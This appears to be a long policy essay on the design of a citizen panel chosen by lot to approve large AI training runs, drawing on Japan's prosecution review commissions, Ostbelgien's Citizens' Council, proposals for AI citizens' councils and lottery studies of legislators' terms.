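Longer terms lower the cost because fewer former members are under the ban at any time. For a panel with n seats, terms of t years and a ban of b years, the number is about n × b / t. With twelve seats and a two-year ban, that makes 24 people for one-year terms, 12 for two-year terms and 6 for four-year terms. At $100,000 each, the annual bill would be $2.4 million, $1.2 million or $600,000. By comparison, a ten-week run on 100,000 chips would cost about $336 million at $2 per chip per hour.

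The money is therefore affordable even with short terms. The burden on members is harder to justify, because someone who serves for one year would face two years of restrictions. Short terms also mean more people to monitor.

The government can't outbid an AI company, but paying former members a public salary gives them something to lose. If the government pays monthly and stops when a former member breaks the rules, it avoids the weakness of the British penalty, which is having to recover money the member has already spent.

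### What a company could offer

Job bans usually last one or two years because, according to Silvia Vannutelli, an economist at Northwestern University's Institute for Policy Research, political connections lose their value over time. Florida's lobbying ban lasts six years. In *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, Emery and Faccio (2025) found that companies were more likely to win government contracts after appointing a regulator who had left within the previous two years, and they think the regulators' knowledge explains it. A keyholder's knowledge would probably go out of date quickly too, since models and safety tests change often.

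A reward for a vote keeps its value much better. For a member who discounts future money at 10% a year, a promise of $1 million is worth about $826,000 today if it is due in two years, and about $621,000 if it is due in five. The ban helps mainly by making the promise unreliable, because the company can't safely put it in writing and the manager who made it may have left by the time it is due. A reasonable rule would ban industry jobs for about two years, to protect confidential knowledge, and then require former members to declare any income from the industry for several more years.

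A company could also reward a former keyholder without hiring them, by funding a charity they run, sponsoring their research, investing in their business or hiring their daughter. Florence applied its bans to relatives as well as office-holders, but a modern panel could hardly bar a member's adult children from working in a major industry when they never agreed to the restriction. Requiring the member to report such jobs would be fairer. For members themselves, the ban should cover anything of value from an AI developer or its agents.

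Shares need a stricter rule, because a member who holds shares in a company gains when they approve its training run, and perhaps also when they block a competitor's. One state law on utility commissioners, included in a compilation by the Missouri Public Service Commission, requires a commissioner who acquires shares in a regulated company, even involuntarily, to sell them within a reasonable time or lose the office. A panel could adopt the same rule for directly held shares, but it would probably have to exempt ordinary pension and index funds, since otherwise the lottery would disqualify a large part of the population.

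Job offers can also cause trouble while a member is still serving. Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors* notes that US federal law requires officials to step aside from certain matters while they negotiate for a job. On a panel that needs 8 of 12 signatures, stepping aside has the same effect as refusing. If members had to step aside from any request that affected a possible employer, a company could block a competitor's run by opening job talks with five of them. A better rule would forbid such talks until the term ends and require members to report any approach, without disqualifying a member who turned it down.

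## Japan's prosecution review commissions

Each of Japan's prosecution review commissions has eleven citizens, chosen by lottery, who can put someone on trial after professional prosecutors have twice declined to. Members serve for six months, three times as long as a Florentine prior. Their decisions can be binding and sometimes depend on technical evidence, so their record is one of the closest tests of how ordinary people use such power during a short term.

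### Six months in office

The commissions date from the Allied occupation after the Second World War. The occupation authorities suggested that Japan elect its prosecutors or let American-style grand juries decide whom to charge. The Japanese government resisted both ideas, as Mari Hirayama explains in *検察審査会の強制起訴制度* (2020), a study of the commissions' powers. The 1948 compromise was a body of citizens who would review decisions not to prosecute and give their opinion.

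Japan has 165 commissions, according to the Japanese Ministry of Justice's *White paper on crime 2012* (2012). Officials draw the members from the electoral roll. They also draw eleven reserves to stand in for absent members, as the Courts of Japan's *55周年を迎えた検察審査会* (2003) explains. A compute panel could also draw reserves so that an illness need not leave a seat empty.

About half the members leave every three months. Kariya City's *検察審査会制度について* lists five people joining on 1 February, six on 1 May, five on 1 August and six on 1 November. The city explains that the remaining members' experience helps reviews run smoothly. Those members have served for three months. Newcomers make up about half of the commission at each rotation, compared with a third of the standing citizens' council in Ostbelgien, a region of Belgium.

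The most serious decisions need eight of the eleven votes, so any four members can block one. The newcomers and the members who stayed on each number five or six, so either group can block such a decision if its members vote together.

Members get little practice in six months. The commissions completed reviews of 2,329 suspects in 2018, about 14 per commission, or seven during one member's term. Caseloads vary between busy and quiet districts, but a typical member probably sees only a handful of cases.

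### How citizens can force a trial

A review starts when a victim or other complainant challenges a prosecutor's decision to drop a case, or when a majority of the commission decides to look into it. Members read the investigation file and can call the complainant, the prosecutor or witnesses. A simple majority can accept the prosecutor's decision or ask the prosecutor to reconsider it, but a finding that the suspect should face charges needs eight votes.

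Until 2009, prosecutors could ignore any of these findings. Under a reform that took effect that May, an eight-vote finding for charges leads to a second review if prosecutors refuse again or do not respond within about three months. During that review, the commission must hear the prosecutor's views and take advice from a lawyer. If eight members vote for charges again, a court appoints another lawyer to indict and prosecute the suspect.

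The commission appoints its legal adviser for one case only. The adviser has to explain the law without steering the discussion, which Hirayama calls a delicate balance. The adviser is optional during the first review, and in 2018 commissions appointed one for only 43 of the 2,329 suspects. An adviser who leaves when the case ends has less chance to build influence than Florence's long-serving chancellor had.

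Second reviews are rare. The Courts of Japan's *検察審査会の事件の処理状況*, the official statistics, count 66 suspects whose cases reached that stage between May 2009 and the end of 2025. Commissions voted to indict 16 of them. With so few cases across 165 commissions, almost everyone who votes on a forced indictment does so only once. Doubling the term would barely change that. Members of a compute panel that receives a few very large requests among many routine ones would also have little experience with the large ones, unless they practised on past or invented requests.

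### The indictment of Ichiro Ozawa

In 2010 Ichiro Ozawa was one of the most powerful people in Japan's ruling party. Prosecutors had investigated his political fund for allegedly misstating more than ¥700 million in its reports (JURIST, *Former Japan ruling party leader seeks dismissal of corruption charges*, 2010), but decided not to charge him. A citizens' group challenged the decision.

On 27 April, a Tokyo commission voted unanimously that Ozawa should face charges. The Japan Times' *Second take on Mr. Ozawa* (2010) noted that, the day before, another Tokyo commission had backed the decision not to prosecute the prime minister, Yukio Hatoyama, in a similar case. This suggests that the members who voted to charge Ozawa were not simply following a general mood against politicians.

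Prosecutors reinvestigated Ozawa and, for lack of evidence, again declined to indict him, according to The Japan Times' *Mr. Ozawa on the ropes* (2010). In September the commission voted a second time to indict him, and announced the decision on 4 October. Court-appointed lawyers brought the charges in January 2011. The Tokyo District Court acquitted Ozawa in April 2012, and a higher court upheld the acquittal.

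The commission had received a report containing false statements before its second vote. In May 2010, during the new investigation, a prosecutor questioned Ozawa's former aide Tomohiro Ishikawa and wrote a report describing an exchange that had not taken place. Ishikawa had secretly recorded the interview, and the recording later exposed the discrepancy. The court criticised prosecutors for sending the commission the report, but did not treat the indictment as invalid for that reason.

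The members' names are secret, but the rotation dates show which groups were in office for each vote, if the Tokyo commission followed the calendar that Kariya City describes.

| Joined | Seats | At the April vote | At the September vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2009 | 6 | Almost six months in office | Term over |
| 1 February 2010 | 5 | Almost three months in office | Term over |
| 1 May 2010 | 6 | Not yet in office | Over four months in office |
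| 1 August 2010 | 5 | Not yet in office | One to two months in office |

The two panels therefore had no regular members in common. This depended partly on timing, because the first vote came three days before a changeover. If it had come a week later, the six members who joined in May could have taken part in both votes. A compute panel that wants two independent decisions should explicitly require different members for each.

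Inexperience is a poor explanation for the first vote. Six members were about to finish their terms and the other five had served almost three months, so the commission was about as experienced as one can be under this system. The prosecutor wrote the false report after the vote, so it cannot explain the vote either.

Five members had joined less than two months before the second vote, and the commission had the false report. Both could have affected the vote. But members would have needed the recording or Ishikawa's own account, not longer service, to discover that a prosecutor had misreported an interview. The first panel's unanimous vote suggests that the second might have reached eight votes even without the report, but nobody can know because the deliberations were secret.

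A panel deciding whether to hold a trial could reasonably see the same evidence differently from a court deciding whether to convict, so Ozawa's acquittal does not by itself show that the indictment was a mistake. The commission "strongly suspected" a conspiracy between him and his aides (The Japan Times, 2010). The trial court accepted that he had approved his aides' handling of the fund reports, but found no proof that he knew it was unlawful.

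For a compute panel, the case supports access to original records more strongly than it supports longer terms. If an auditor reports on a model's safety tests, keyholders should be able to see the logs and question the people who ran them. Since few citizens could check the logs themselves, keyholders could then have an independent engineer check a sample.

### Tokyo Electric and the tsunami forecast

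The case against executives of the Tokyo Electric Power Company depended more on technical evidence. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami disabled safety systems at the company's nuclear plant in Fukushima. Groups of citizens filed criminal complaints, but in September 2013 prosecutors declined to charge any of the 42 people they investigated. The prosecutors argued that experts could not have predicted the size of the earthquake and tsunami, according to Japan Disasters Archive's *Inquest panel calls for indictments against former TEPCO executives*.

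In July 2014 a Tokyo commission called for charges. It pointed out that, before the accident, the company had estimated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres. Prosecutors again refused to bring charges. A year later the commission voted for the second time to indict three former executives: the chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, and two vice presidents, Sakae Muto and Ichiro Takekuro. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Japan* notes that all three had been responsible for planning against major disasters.

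The trial court acquitted Katsumata, Muto and Takekuro in September 2019 because it did not consider the tsunami foreseeable. The Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and Takekuro in March 2025, after Katsumata had died.

Nobody could have served in both July 2014 and July 2015, so two separate groups of citizens reached the same conclusion. At least eight of the 11 members voted for charges each time, or at least 16 of 22 in total. The decision is therefore hard to blame on one badly chosen or badly informed panel, although both groups could have shared the public's anger about the accident.

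The commission and the prosecutors agreed that the 15.7-metre estimate existed but disagreed about how much a company should do in response to an uncertain forecast of a catastrophe. A longer term would help a member understand how engineers had made the forecast, but it would not settle how cautious the company should have been. Compute keyholders would face the same problem if a safety test suggested a small chance of very serious harm. Technical advisers can help them judge how likely the harm is, but the keyholders still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

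The timing of the votes suggests that short terms also rush decisions. The commission announced its first Tokyo Electric decision on 31 July 2014, the last day of five members' terms, and took the second on 17 July 2015, two weeks before the next changeover. Ozawa's first panel also voted just before losing six members. Two famous cases cannot establish a pattern, but one would be unsurprising, because members who have read a long file would rather decide than explain it to five or six newcomers. A compute panel could avoid this rush by letting departing members finish requests they have already started, provided their replacements do not also vote on those requests.

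### Few convictions

By June 2020, commissions had forced indictments in nine cases with 13 defendants. Courts convicted only two of them, a mayor who had to pay ¥9,000 for assaulting an employee and a judo instructor who received a suspended sentence after a child was injured in his class. By comparison, Japanese courts convict 99.89% of all defendants and about 97% of those who contest the charges.

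These results worry people who doubt that lay members can judge evidence. A trial is a heavy burden even when it ends in acquittal, and suspects have no right to put their side to the commission beforehand. Hirayama describes a 1974 case in which a commission's advice led prosecutors to reopen an investigation and charge someone they had released. The acquittal became final 25 years later. After Ozawa's trial, The Japan Times' *Jury out on if inquest system lived up to role* (2012) found legal experts divided over whether the commissions could act fairly.

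Supporters reply that the system should produce a low conviction rate. Prosecutors charge people only when they think conviction is highly likely, and commissions review the cases prosecutors drop. Some Japanese scholars want more of these doubtful cases to go to court, so that judges decide them in public rather than prosecutors in private.

Almost any result can also appear to vindicate the prosecutors, a problem Hirayama and David Johnson examined in *Japan's Reformed Prosecution Review Commission* (2019). Prosecutors seem to have made good decisions if few people ask for reviews, if many people ask but commissions rarely force an indictment, or if commissions force many indictments and the courts acquit.

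The conviction figures cover too few cases to show that commissions judge badly. Two defendants never received a verdict on the evidence, one because the time limit for prosecution had passed and the other, a Chinese fishing captain, because he had gone home. Two cases had three defendants each, so counting defendants separately overstates the number of independent decisions. The citizens' side won two of seven cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 71% for the underlying conviction rate.

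Forced indictments are also a small part of what commissions do. In 2018 they found that charges were appropriate for three of the 2,329 suspects. They more often persuade prosecutors to reconsider. From 2009 to 2018, prosecutors reconsidered 1,139 dropped charges after commissions objected, and brought charges in 194 cases (17%). The prosecutors presumably expected to win these cases, so the commissions seem to have found real gaps in the first decisions. This makes the favourable reading more convincing, though it does little for the people who were acquitted after a long trial.

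Citizens do not appear to have become eager to overrule prosecutors in recent years. The courts' statistics record only one vote for a forced indictment from 2021 to 2025. In April 2026, the Tokyo No. 5 commission, which had indicted both Ozawa and the Tokyo Electric executives, upheld a decision not to charge eight former leaders of a ruling-party faction (Jiji Press, *Japan Panel Backs Decision Not to Indict 8 Ex-Abe Faction Members*, 2026).

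A compute panel would have less protection against its own mistakes than a prosecution review commission has. When a commission forces a weak case to trial, judges examine the evidence before anyone is punished. A training run approved by a panel might start without court review.

The two-vote rule may be more useful to copy than the six-month term. A panel could require a second vote by different members before approving a run against its safety advisers' recommendation. An outsider trying to buy the approval would have to influence two groups, and might not know who would be in the second. By Kariya City's calendar, officials did not draw the members who joined in August 2010 until June, after the first Ozawa vote. A second vote also causes delay, and in the Ozawa case it came about five months after the first.

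### Better advice before longer terms

Reformers have mostly focused on the information members receive. In 2016 the Japan Federation of Bar Associations proposed that commissions appoint legal advisers during the first review whenever the law or evidence is difficult, and that they be allowed to appoint more than one. Members would then have advice before the first vote, which matters because prosecutors have to reconsider after that vote and the suspect may already face public suspicion.

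The legal scholar Hideaki Kawasaki wants suspects to have a lawyer and a chance to answer the allegations. He also wants prosecutors to disclose all their evidence and the internal papers explaining their decision. Full disclosure might have helped in the Ozawa case if it had included a recording of the interview, but Ishikawa had made the only known recording himself. Nobuo Oda's *検察審査会制度を問い直す* (2014) goes further and proposes a new body to oversee prosecutors and hear complaints.

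Before the commissions gained binding power, some people wanted stricter voting rules. A collection of public comments at Kagoshima University includes a proposal to require unanimous votes for charges and a warning that lay members could judge only by instinct. A unanimity rule would not have stopped the first Ozawa panel, which was unanimous, and might not have stopped the second.

These proposals would change the evidence, the advice or the votes required, but not the six-month term. Longer terms might help commissions use their little-used power to recommend improvements to prosecutors' general practices, which requires someone to notice a problem across several cases. Commissions made 26 such recommendations in 1949, their first full year, and none from 2020 to 2025. A member who sees seven cases may struggle to spot a pattern, but short terms alone cannot explain the decline if members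 were able to do so in 1949.

Secrecy makes the effects of experience hard to study further. Hirayama reports that courts consistently refuse interviews about the commissions, and that even complainants do not learn which evidence the members considered. She suggests the legal adviser could explain each decision at a press conference. The courts could also compare votes just before and after each changeover, when the mix of experience shifts suddenly, without revealing how any individual voted. They would need to compare similar cases and allow for members hurrying to finish before their terms end.

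## Standing citizens' councils and the AI councils proposed in 2026

Japan's commissions decide individual cases. A few governments have instead given citizens chosen by lot a permanent, usually advisory role alongside elected politicians. Political theorists have argued for years about how long members of such bodies should serve, and in 2026 several writers proposed similar bodies for AI.

### Ostbelgien's Citizens' Council

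Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium, has fewer than 80,000 people and its own parliament. In February 2019 the parliament voted to create a permanent Citizens' Council, which started work that September. It was the first such council with a basis in legislation, according to *A New Wave of Deliberative Democracy* (Chwalisz 2019). The Council chooses subjects and calls separate citizens' assemblies to discuss them. Each assembly decides the wording of its own question and picks the experts it hears, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact*. The assembly makes recommendations to parliament, and the Council follows up on them.

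GrenzEcho (2019), a local newspaper, described the original rules. The Council had 24 members who served 18-month terms. Every six months, eight left and were replaced by past assembly members chosen by lot. Sven Hartmann, whom Mehr Demokratie interviewed in *You can never do enough for integration*, joined the Council this way after being one of 30 people in the fifth assembly.

New councillors therefore arrive with some experience of questioning experts and dealing with politicians. A compute panel could copy this by having an advisory assembly consider past or invented requests, then drawing its keyholders from the people who had completed it. Members would do much of their learning before they had a vote that anyone would have reason to bribe them for.

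The drawback is the small pool. On the original schedule, the Council needed 16 new members a year, or 64 between its launch and the end of 2023. Five assemblies had met by then, and if each had 30 members, more than 40% of the 150 participants would have had to join the Council. An outsider could get to know most of a pool that size before the draw, much as Florentine insiders knew whose names were in the bags. The people willing to continue would probably also be more interested in politics than the average citizen.

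### Continuity after five years

Deliberative Democracy Digest's five-year review, *Das Ostbelgien-Modell*, reports that Ostbelgien's citizens and staff had to work out the procedure largely without a guide. The pandemic disrupted the first three rounds. Parliament later changed the rules, and a new parliament took over in 2024. The review suggests that "evolving" describes the system better than "permanent".

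Much of this learning was about how to run the process, and councillors who left after 18 months took what they had learned with them. The permanent secretariat stayed, and it also writes the regular reports that the Council uses to check whether politicians have carried out the recommendations. The Council therefore depends on its staff for this evidence as well as for knowledge of how to run the process.

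The follow-up can take almost as long as a councillor's term. Parliament published its opinion on one assembly's recommendations in November 2023 and debated a report on their implementation in March 2025, more than 16 months later. On the original schedule, at most eight of the 24 councillors in office when the opinion was published could still have been serving at the time of the debate.

Compute keyholders would have the same problem, since many would leave before anyone knew whether a run they approved had caused harm. A member who never learns how earlier decisions turned out can become more confident without making better decisions. The panel could help by keeping a file on each past request, including what happened afterwards, and having new members study those files.

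There is much less evidence on individual councillors, and figures on how many leave early are hard to find. Observers of the second assembly, in 2021, surveyed its members several times, but only some responded. Drop-out rates from Ostbelgien would be only a rough guide to those for keyholders, who would face background checks, job bans and more pressure.

The 18-month term may no longer apply. The regional broadcaster BRF reported that parliament aligned the Council's term with that of the assemblies five years after the founding decree. The same reform allowed parliament's leadership to propose subjects, though the Council would still choose from three proposals.

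Carnegie UK's *Deliberative Case Study The Ostbelgien Model* (2026) credits the system with easier access to low-income housing, places for residents' relatives on the boards of assisted-living facilities, and money to attract young people into nursing. These changes are useful, but no company stands to gain hundreds of millions of dollars from them, so even a spotless record would be little evidence that the system can resist bribery.

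Paris has had a permanent citizens' assembly since 2021. Its 100 members are residents drawn by lot, who serve for about a year and leave together. A group that starts and finishes together can complete one project without stopping to brief newcomers, but its members all begin as novices.

### The dispute over terms

John Gastil and Erik Olin Wright proposed filling one chamber of a two-chamber legislature by lot, with terms long enough for members to become competent at making law. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero would divide lawmaking among many single-issue legislatures, such as one for health and another for transport. Each would have 300 members serving three-year terms, with 100 replaced every year, so two-thirds would always have at least a year's experience.

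The main objection to the Gastil and Wright chamber is that a lottery makes its members equal only formally. Owen and Smith (2018) argue in *Sortition, Rotation and Mandate* that people with money and connections can still put pressure on members once they take their seats. They say earlier bodies chosen by lot resisted this pressure because they also had short terms, a limited job and, where it mattered, a lottery for internal posts. Athenian juries had 501 to 1,501 members and sat for one day. Modern assemblies are also brief. British Columbia's, one of the longest, brought 160 people together for a dozen weekends over 11 months.

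Owen and Smith found no precedent for a body chosen by lot that held significant public power without regular rotation. They also warn against taking too much comfort from the good record of modern assemblies, which may have escaped manipulation because they had so little power. Criminal juries may be a better comparison. The law protects them by punishing tampering and, in extreme cases, isolating the jurors. Courts rarely need to isolate jurors now, perhaps because the possibility deters people from tampering.

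A compute panel could use both protections, but isolation works only for short periods. Members could spend the week of a major decision in a hotel without phones, but not a whole two-year term. Isolation would also come too late if a company had befriended a member a year earlier.

Shorter terms create a different problem, which Bagg's *Sortition as Anti-Corruption* explains using the example of a citizen legislature. Lawmaking is so open-ended that members would need years of training to form independent opinions. During those years they would make alliances, start thinking about political careers and absorb the assumptions of the people around them. If they served for less time, they would depend more on the facilitators who chose the experts and framed the questions, and lobbyists would target the facilitators instead.

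Guerrero's narrower subjects would let members learn faster, but Bagg doubts that anyone can separate the subjects cleanly. If each legislature deals with one subject, whoever coordinates the legislatures has to decide how much money goes to health and how much to transport.

Bagg would therefore give citizens a narrower task. His "citizen oversight juries" would apply well-defined standards to decide between rival claimants in particular cases. Jurors would need little training, so facilitators would have few chances to steer them, and they would have no public career to protect. He also distinguishes independence from representation. A body usually needs thousands of members to represent a large population accurately, while a trial jury can stop an abuse of power with only a few. By this reasoning, a small compute panel could claim to be hard to bribe, but not to represent the public.

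### Testing the arguments on a yes-or-no body

The competence argument is somewhat weaker when members only approve or refuse requests. A keyholder mainly needs to spot a misleading file, and does not have to draft laws, build a majority for them or divide a budget. A month of practice on invented requests could teach members to spot misleading files better than an extra year in office would.

Guerrero's plan suits a compute panel better than a legislature. The panel has one subject and no budget to divide, so Bagg's objection mostly does not apply. It does apply when an official argues that a risky run is necessary for national security or would speed up medical research. Members then have to weigh benefits they were not trained to assess, and they will probably rely on the official who made the argument.

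Owen and Smith ask for a limited mandate as well as rotation. A compute panel already has a limited mandate, because it only answers requests that other people bring. This limits the damage a captured member can do, but it does not make a member less valuable to bribe. A legislator might help a company in dozens of small ways over several years, and the company could not be sure of any of them. A keyholder's vote on a $336 million training run is a single act on a known date, so an outsider knows exactly what to pay for.

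The Athenian juries are also imperfect evidence for short terms, because their size helped protect them from bribery. Bribing half of a 501-member jury in one morning would have been difficult even if the same men had sat all year. Owen and Smith recognise this and would sharply increase the membership of a citizen legislature. A compute panel is unlikely to have hundreds of keyholders, because each would need to see confidential files.

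An AI council could instead assign members to requests at random, as courts assign jurors. Suppose 60 trained citizens serve for two years, and a lottery chooses 12 of them for each request. If eight must approve, an outsider who wants to block the run needs five refusals. Bribing five of the 60 before the draw would almost certainly fail, because the chance that all five are drawn is about 1 in 6,900. The outsider would have to bribe 25 of the 60 to get an average of five on the panel. Members could then serve long enough to learn the work without anyone knowing in advance which requests they would decide.

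The larger pool also has drawbacks. The government would have to train and monitor 60 people, and each member would need more practice cases because they would sit on only a fifth of the requests. The draw would also have to happen shortly before the decision. If the panel then took a week to read the file, an outsider who learned the members' names would have a week to reach them, though isolating the members could help.

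A compute panel resembles one of Bagg's oversight juries but may lack two of his conditions. His jurors choose between rival claimants, so each side has a reason to expose the other's weak points. A compute request has one applicant with a large budget, and nobody represents the people whom the run might harm. The panel could fix this by paying an independent team to argue against every large request.

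Well-defined standards are harder to supply. Whether a run is "safe enough" is almost as open-ended as a question of law. People who agree on the evidence can still disagree about the answer, as prosecutors and citizens did over the tsunami forecast at Fukushima. A rule requiring 600 independent trials without an escape is much narrower. Meeting it would make an escape rate above 0.5% unlikely, and keyholders would mainly have to check that the trials were run honestly and in full.

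Such a rule would soon need revision, because models change quickly and developers would learn to pass that test. Whoever revised it would take over much of the keyholders' power. If officials could reduce the 600 trials to 100 without the panel's consent, a developer could lobby the officials instead of the keyholders.

Another weakness is that members can only approve or reject a request. A company can ask for 100,000 chips when 60,000 would do, knowing that members who want to allow some version of the run must approve the full amount. Letting the panel attach conditions would solve this, but members would then be negotiating with experienced executives, which takes more skill than voting. A simpler option is to let members return a request once with written reasons and leave the company to propose a smaller or safer run.

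### Frazier's council and its successors

Frazier proposes that a council of 100 citizens choose among AI "constitutions", the documents in which developers describe the values and behaviour they want a model to have. Members would be drawn by lot and serve for two years, after a three-month briefing on how AI works. They would select three constitutions from those submitted by AI companies, research groups and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. A company that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three.

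The briefing comes before the term, so members would not have to vote while they were still learning the basics. It would take up a ninth of their 27 months, compared with a fifth of their total time if the term were one year. This is a modest argument for longer terms, and it concerns the time spent on briefing more than members' competence.

The purpose of the second year is less clear. The chosen constitutions would stay in force for two years, so each council would make only one main choice. Members might see how their choice worked out, but would have few chances to use what they had learned. In an emergency, however, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, could call them back and suggest amendments. Having a trained council available would be useful then, even if it had little to do for most of its term. A compute panel that deals with urgent requests might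 also need members who are on call but rarely busy.

The plan gives a good deal of influence to people outside the council. Experts from government and industry would prepare the briefing, and the Center would analyse the submissions and test the resulting models. Companies could therefore help train the citizens who would later judge those companies' documents. Bagg's concern about facilitators applies here. The council could reduce the risk by publishing the course material and giving the industry's critics an equal share of the teaching.

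A month later, Frazier and the political scientist Andrew Reddie proposed a different arrangement in *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?* (2026). Citizens would work through hypothetical government decisions, such as how to handle a legal dispute or whether to go to war. AI models would then receive the same cases, and agencies would favour the models whose answers and reasoning came closest to the public's. Each round would use a new panel of citizens drawn by lot. The appointed members of the commission in charge would serve staggered six-year terms, and the government could remove them only for cause.

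Frazier and Reddie argue that the panel resists political capture because "no one can pack a lottery". This is true of the draw, but not of the vetting and refusals around it. Their proposal protects the appointed commission with rules modelled on those of the US Sentencing Commission, which also limits either party to a bare majority of seats.

This design avoids the trade-off between skill and exposure by giving the two groups very different terms. The citizens are hard to identify in advance and serve only briefly, while the commission supplies the experience. The weak point is the written record the citizens rely on, which expert committees would prepare. Frazier and Reddie admit that in highly specialised fields the panel will follow whichever expert framing is most persuasive. On a compute panel with the same structure, an outsider seeking influence would ignore the citizens and spend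 six years getting to know the people who prepare the record.

Their cases would stay sealed until the test so that companies could not train models on them. A compute panel could use sealed cases to test its own members. Staff could add an invented request with a known flaw to the real ones and count how many keyholders found the flaw. Comparing new and experienced members over several such tests would show how long the learning period lasts.

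Citizens could also help set the standards that keyholders apply. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* (2026) argues that assemblies are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept in pursuing it. This does not usually require diagnosing an urgent technical incident, so their slowness matters less. A large assembly could meet for several months every two years to set the acceptable level of risk, and a smaller panel could apply that level to each request. The keyholders' job would then be closer to the narrow one Bagg has in mind. The assembly would need no keys, and its members could step down once they had agreed on the level of risk.

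### An assembly to witness a slowdown

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) is a proposal on an international slowdown in AI development by the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt. Hunters who stay together can catch a stag and eat for days, but if one leaves to chase a hare, the stag escapes. Each hunter would prefer the stag and gives up on it only after losing confidence in the others.

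AI companies and governments might likewise accept a slower pace if they could trust their rivals to do the same. Landemore and Tang think this requires a way to verify what each side is doing and a witness that all sides find credible. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access similar to their employees'. But the companies engage these evaluators and set the risk limits they apply, so the evaluators may not convince a competitor, let alone a foreign government. To provide a credible witness, Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that reflects the diversity of humanity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

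A witness has to keep watching for as long as the agreement lasts. An assembly that met for a few weekends could endorse a slowdown but could not report on it two years later. Continued monitoring would need either a standing body that replaces its members gradually or a series of assemblies that share an archive and staff. A government that disliked one assembly's verdict could wait for the next assembly and hope for a different answer. A standing body would be harder to wait out, but its members would become known, and some would live in countries whose governments could threaten them or their families.

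Foreign governments could therefore be a greater danger than companies to members of a global body. A cooling-off rule does nothing about threats, and a short term protects a member only if the government has no reason to punish them after they leave. Secret votes would help more, because a government could not easily tell which of its citizens had voted against it. Secrecy would also prevent members from proving to a briber that they had voted as agreed.

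### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has formal power to help choose the directors of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Its trustees serve one-year terms and have no financial stake in the company. They are not citizens chosen by lot; the sitting trustees choose who fills the seats. In September 2023, Anthropic named the first five trustees, who were specialists in security, AI safety and charitable work.

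Two of the five left before their first year was over. Jason Matheny, head of the RAND research institute, stepped down in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, left in April 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute. The other three were still trustees in mid-2025, well after their first terms ended.

The one-year term is therefore a poor guide to how long a trustee serves. Some left early because their expertise made them useful elsewhere, while the others stayed because the rules allowed renewal. Citizens chosen by lot would have fewer conflicts of this kind. Because colleagues decide on renewal, a trustee who wants to stay also has a reason not to disagree with a settled majority.

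## Experiments on term length and time in office

Athens, Florence and Ostbelgien each combined short terms with several other rules, so their records do not isolate the effect of term length. Some legislatures have come much closer to a proper experiment by drawing lots to decide which members served two years and which served longer. Studies of Italian and Brazilian mayors, and laboratory bribery games, add evidence on what happens as officials and outsiders get to know each other.

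### Legislators who drew lots for their terms

Arkansas, Texas and Illinois redraw their senate districts after each census and then hold elections for every seat at once. To restore staggered terms, they use a lottery to assign each senator a two-year or four-year term. In *Drawing Your Senator from a Jar*, Titiunik (2015) compared the two groups during the two years when they served together. Arkansas had 35 senators, Illinois had 59, and Texas had 31 and held three such lotteries between 1993 and 2003.

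| Senate | Votes missed: two-year and four-year senators | Bills introduced per senator: two-year and four-year |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, 1993 and 1995 | 4.5% and 2.4% | 50.2 and 50.7 |
| Texas, 2003 | 2.9% and 1.1% | 60.1 and 76.9 |
| Arkansas, 2003 | 3.1% and 3.7% | 20.6 and 30.7 |
| Illinois, 2003–04 | 11.1% and 10.7% | 80.0 and 67.6 |

The differences in missed votes in Texas and in bills in Arkansas are statistically significant. The difference in bills in Texas is borderline, and Illinois shows no clear effect on either measure. Senators with shorter terms did not vote more in line with their districts in any of the states, although the usual argument for short terms is that they keep politicians close to the voters.

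The timing of the Texas draw makes the result more convincing. In 1993 the senate met in January but did not draw lots until late March. Before the draw, the two groups missed votes at about the same rate (2.1% and 2.6%). Afterwards, the senators who had drawn two-year terms missed 4.5% of votes and the others missed 2.7%.

The Argentine Congress held larger lotteries. All 254 members of its lower house took office together in December 1983, when military rule ended. The parties divided their members into two equal groups, and a public draw the next month gave one group four-year terms and the other two-year terms. Dal Bó and Rossi (2008), in *Term Length and Political Performance*, tracked 246 of these deputies for two years on six measures of performance, and the four-year group did better on all six. J-PAL's *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians in Argentina* reports the size of the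 differences. The four-year group's floor attendance was 2.5 percentage points higher than the two-year group's 79.8%, and its committee attendance was 6.3 points higher than the two-year group's 50.8%. The four-year deputies also got about twice as many of their own bills passed. On an index of all six measures, the gap was 0.21 standard deviations, which is fairly small.

A second lottery, in 2001, gave 71 senators terms of two, four or six years. Senators with four- or six-year terms introduced 49% more bills than those with two-year terms and scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on a combined index of three measures.

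Even a small difference in attendance matters on a panel that needs a fixed number of signatures. If 12 keyholders attended as rarely as the two-year deputies attended committees, and missed meetings independently, at least eight would be present only 21% of the time. At the four-year deputies' rate, the figure would be 36%. A panel could not function at either rate, so it would have to pay members to attend and penalise absence. Term length would then probably affect attendance much less.

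Introducing more bills does not necessarily lead to better laws. One Argentine deputy introduced 123 bills, and one passed. For a keyholder, the equivalent might be asking many questions about a file, which is a good sign only if some of them are useful.

Both studies also covered the four-year members only during the first half of their terms. The two-year group had an average of one year left, and the four-year group had three. The gap may therefore come from the time remaining rather than term length, and members with long terms may slow down as the end approaches. If they do, the average benefit over a four-year term would be smaller than the measured gap.

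### Why longer terms raised effort

The evidence only partly supports campaigning as the main cause of the gap between the Argentine groups. A legislator who faces an election next year has less time for committee meetings, so the gap should have widened in the second year. It should also have been larger for deputies from distant provinces, who had to travel further to meet their voters. Dal Bó and Rossi found that the gap widened only for committee attendance and committee bills, and that distance made no consistent difference.

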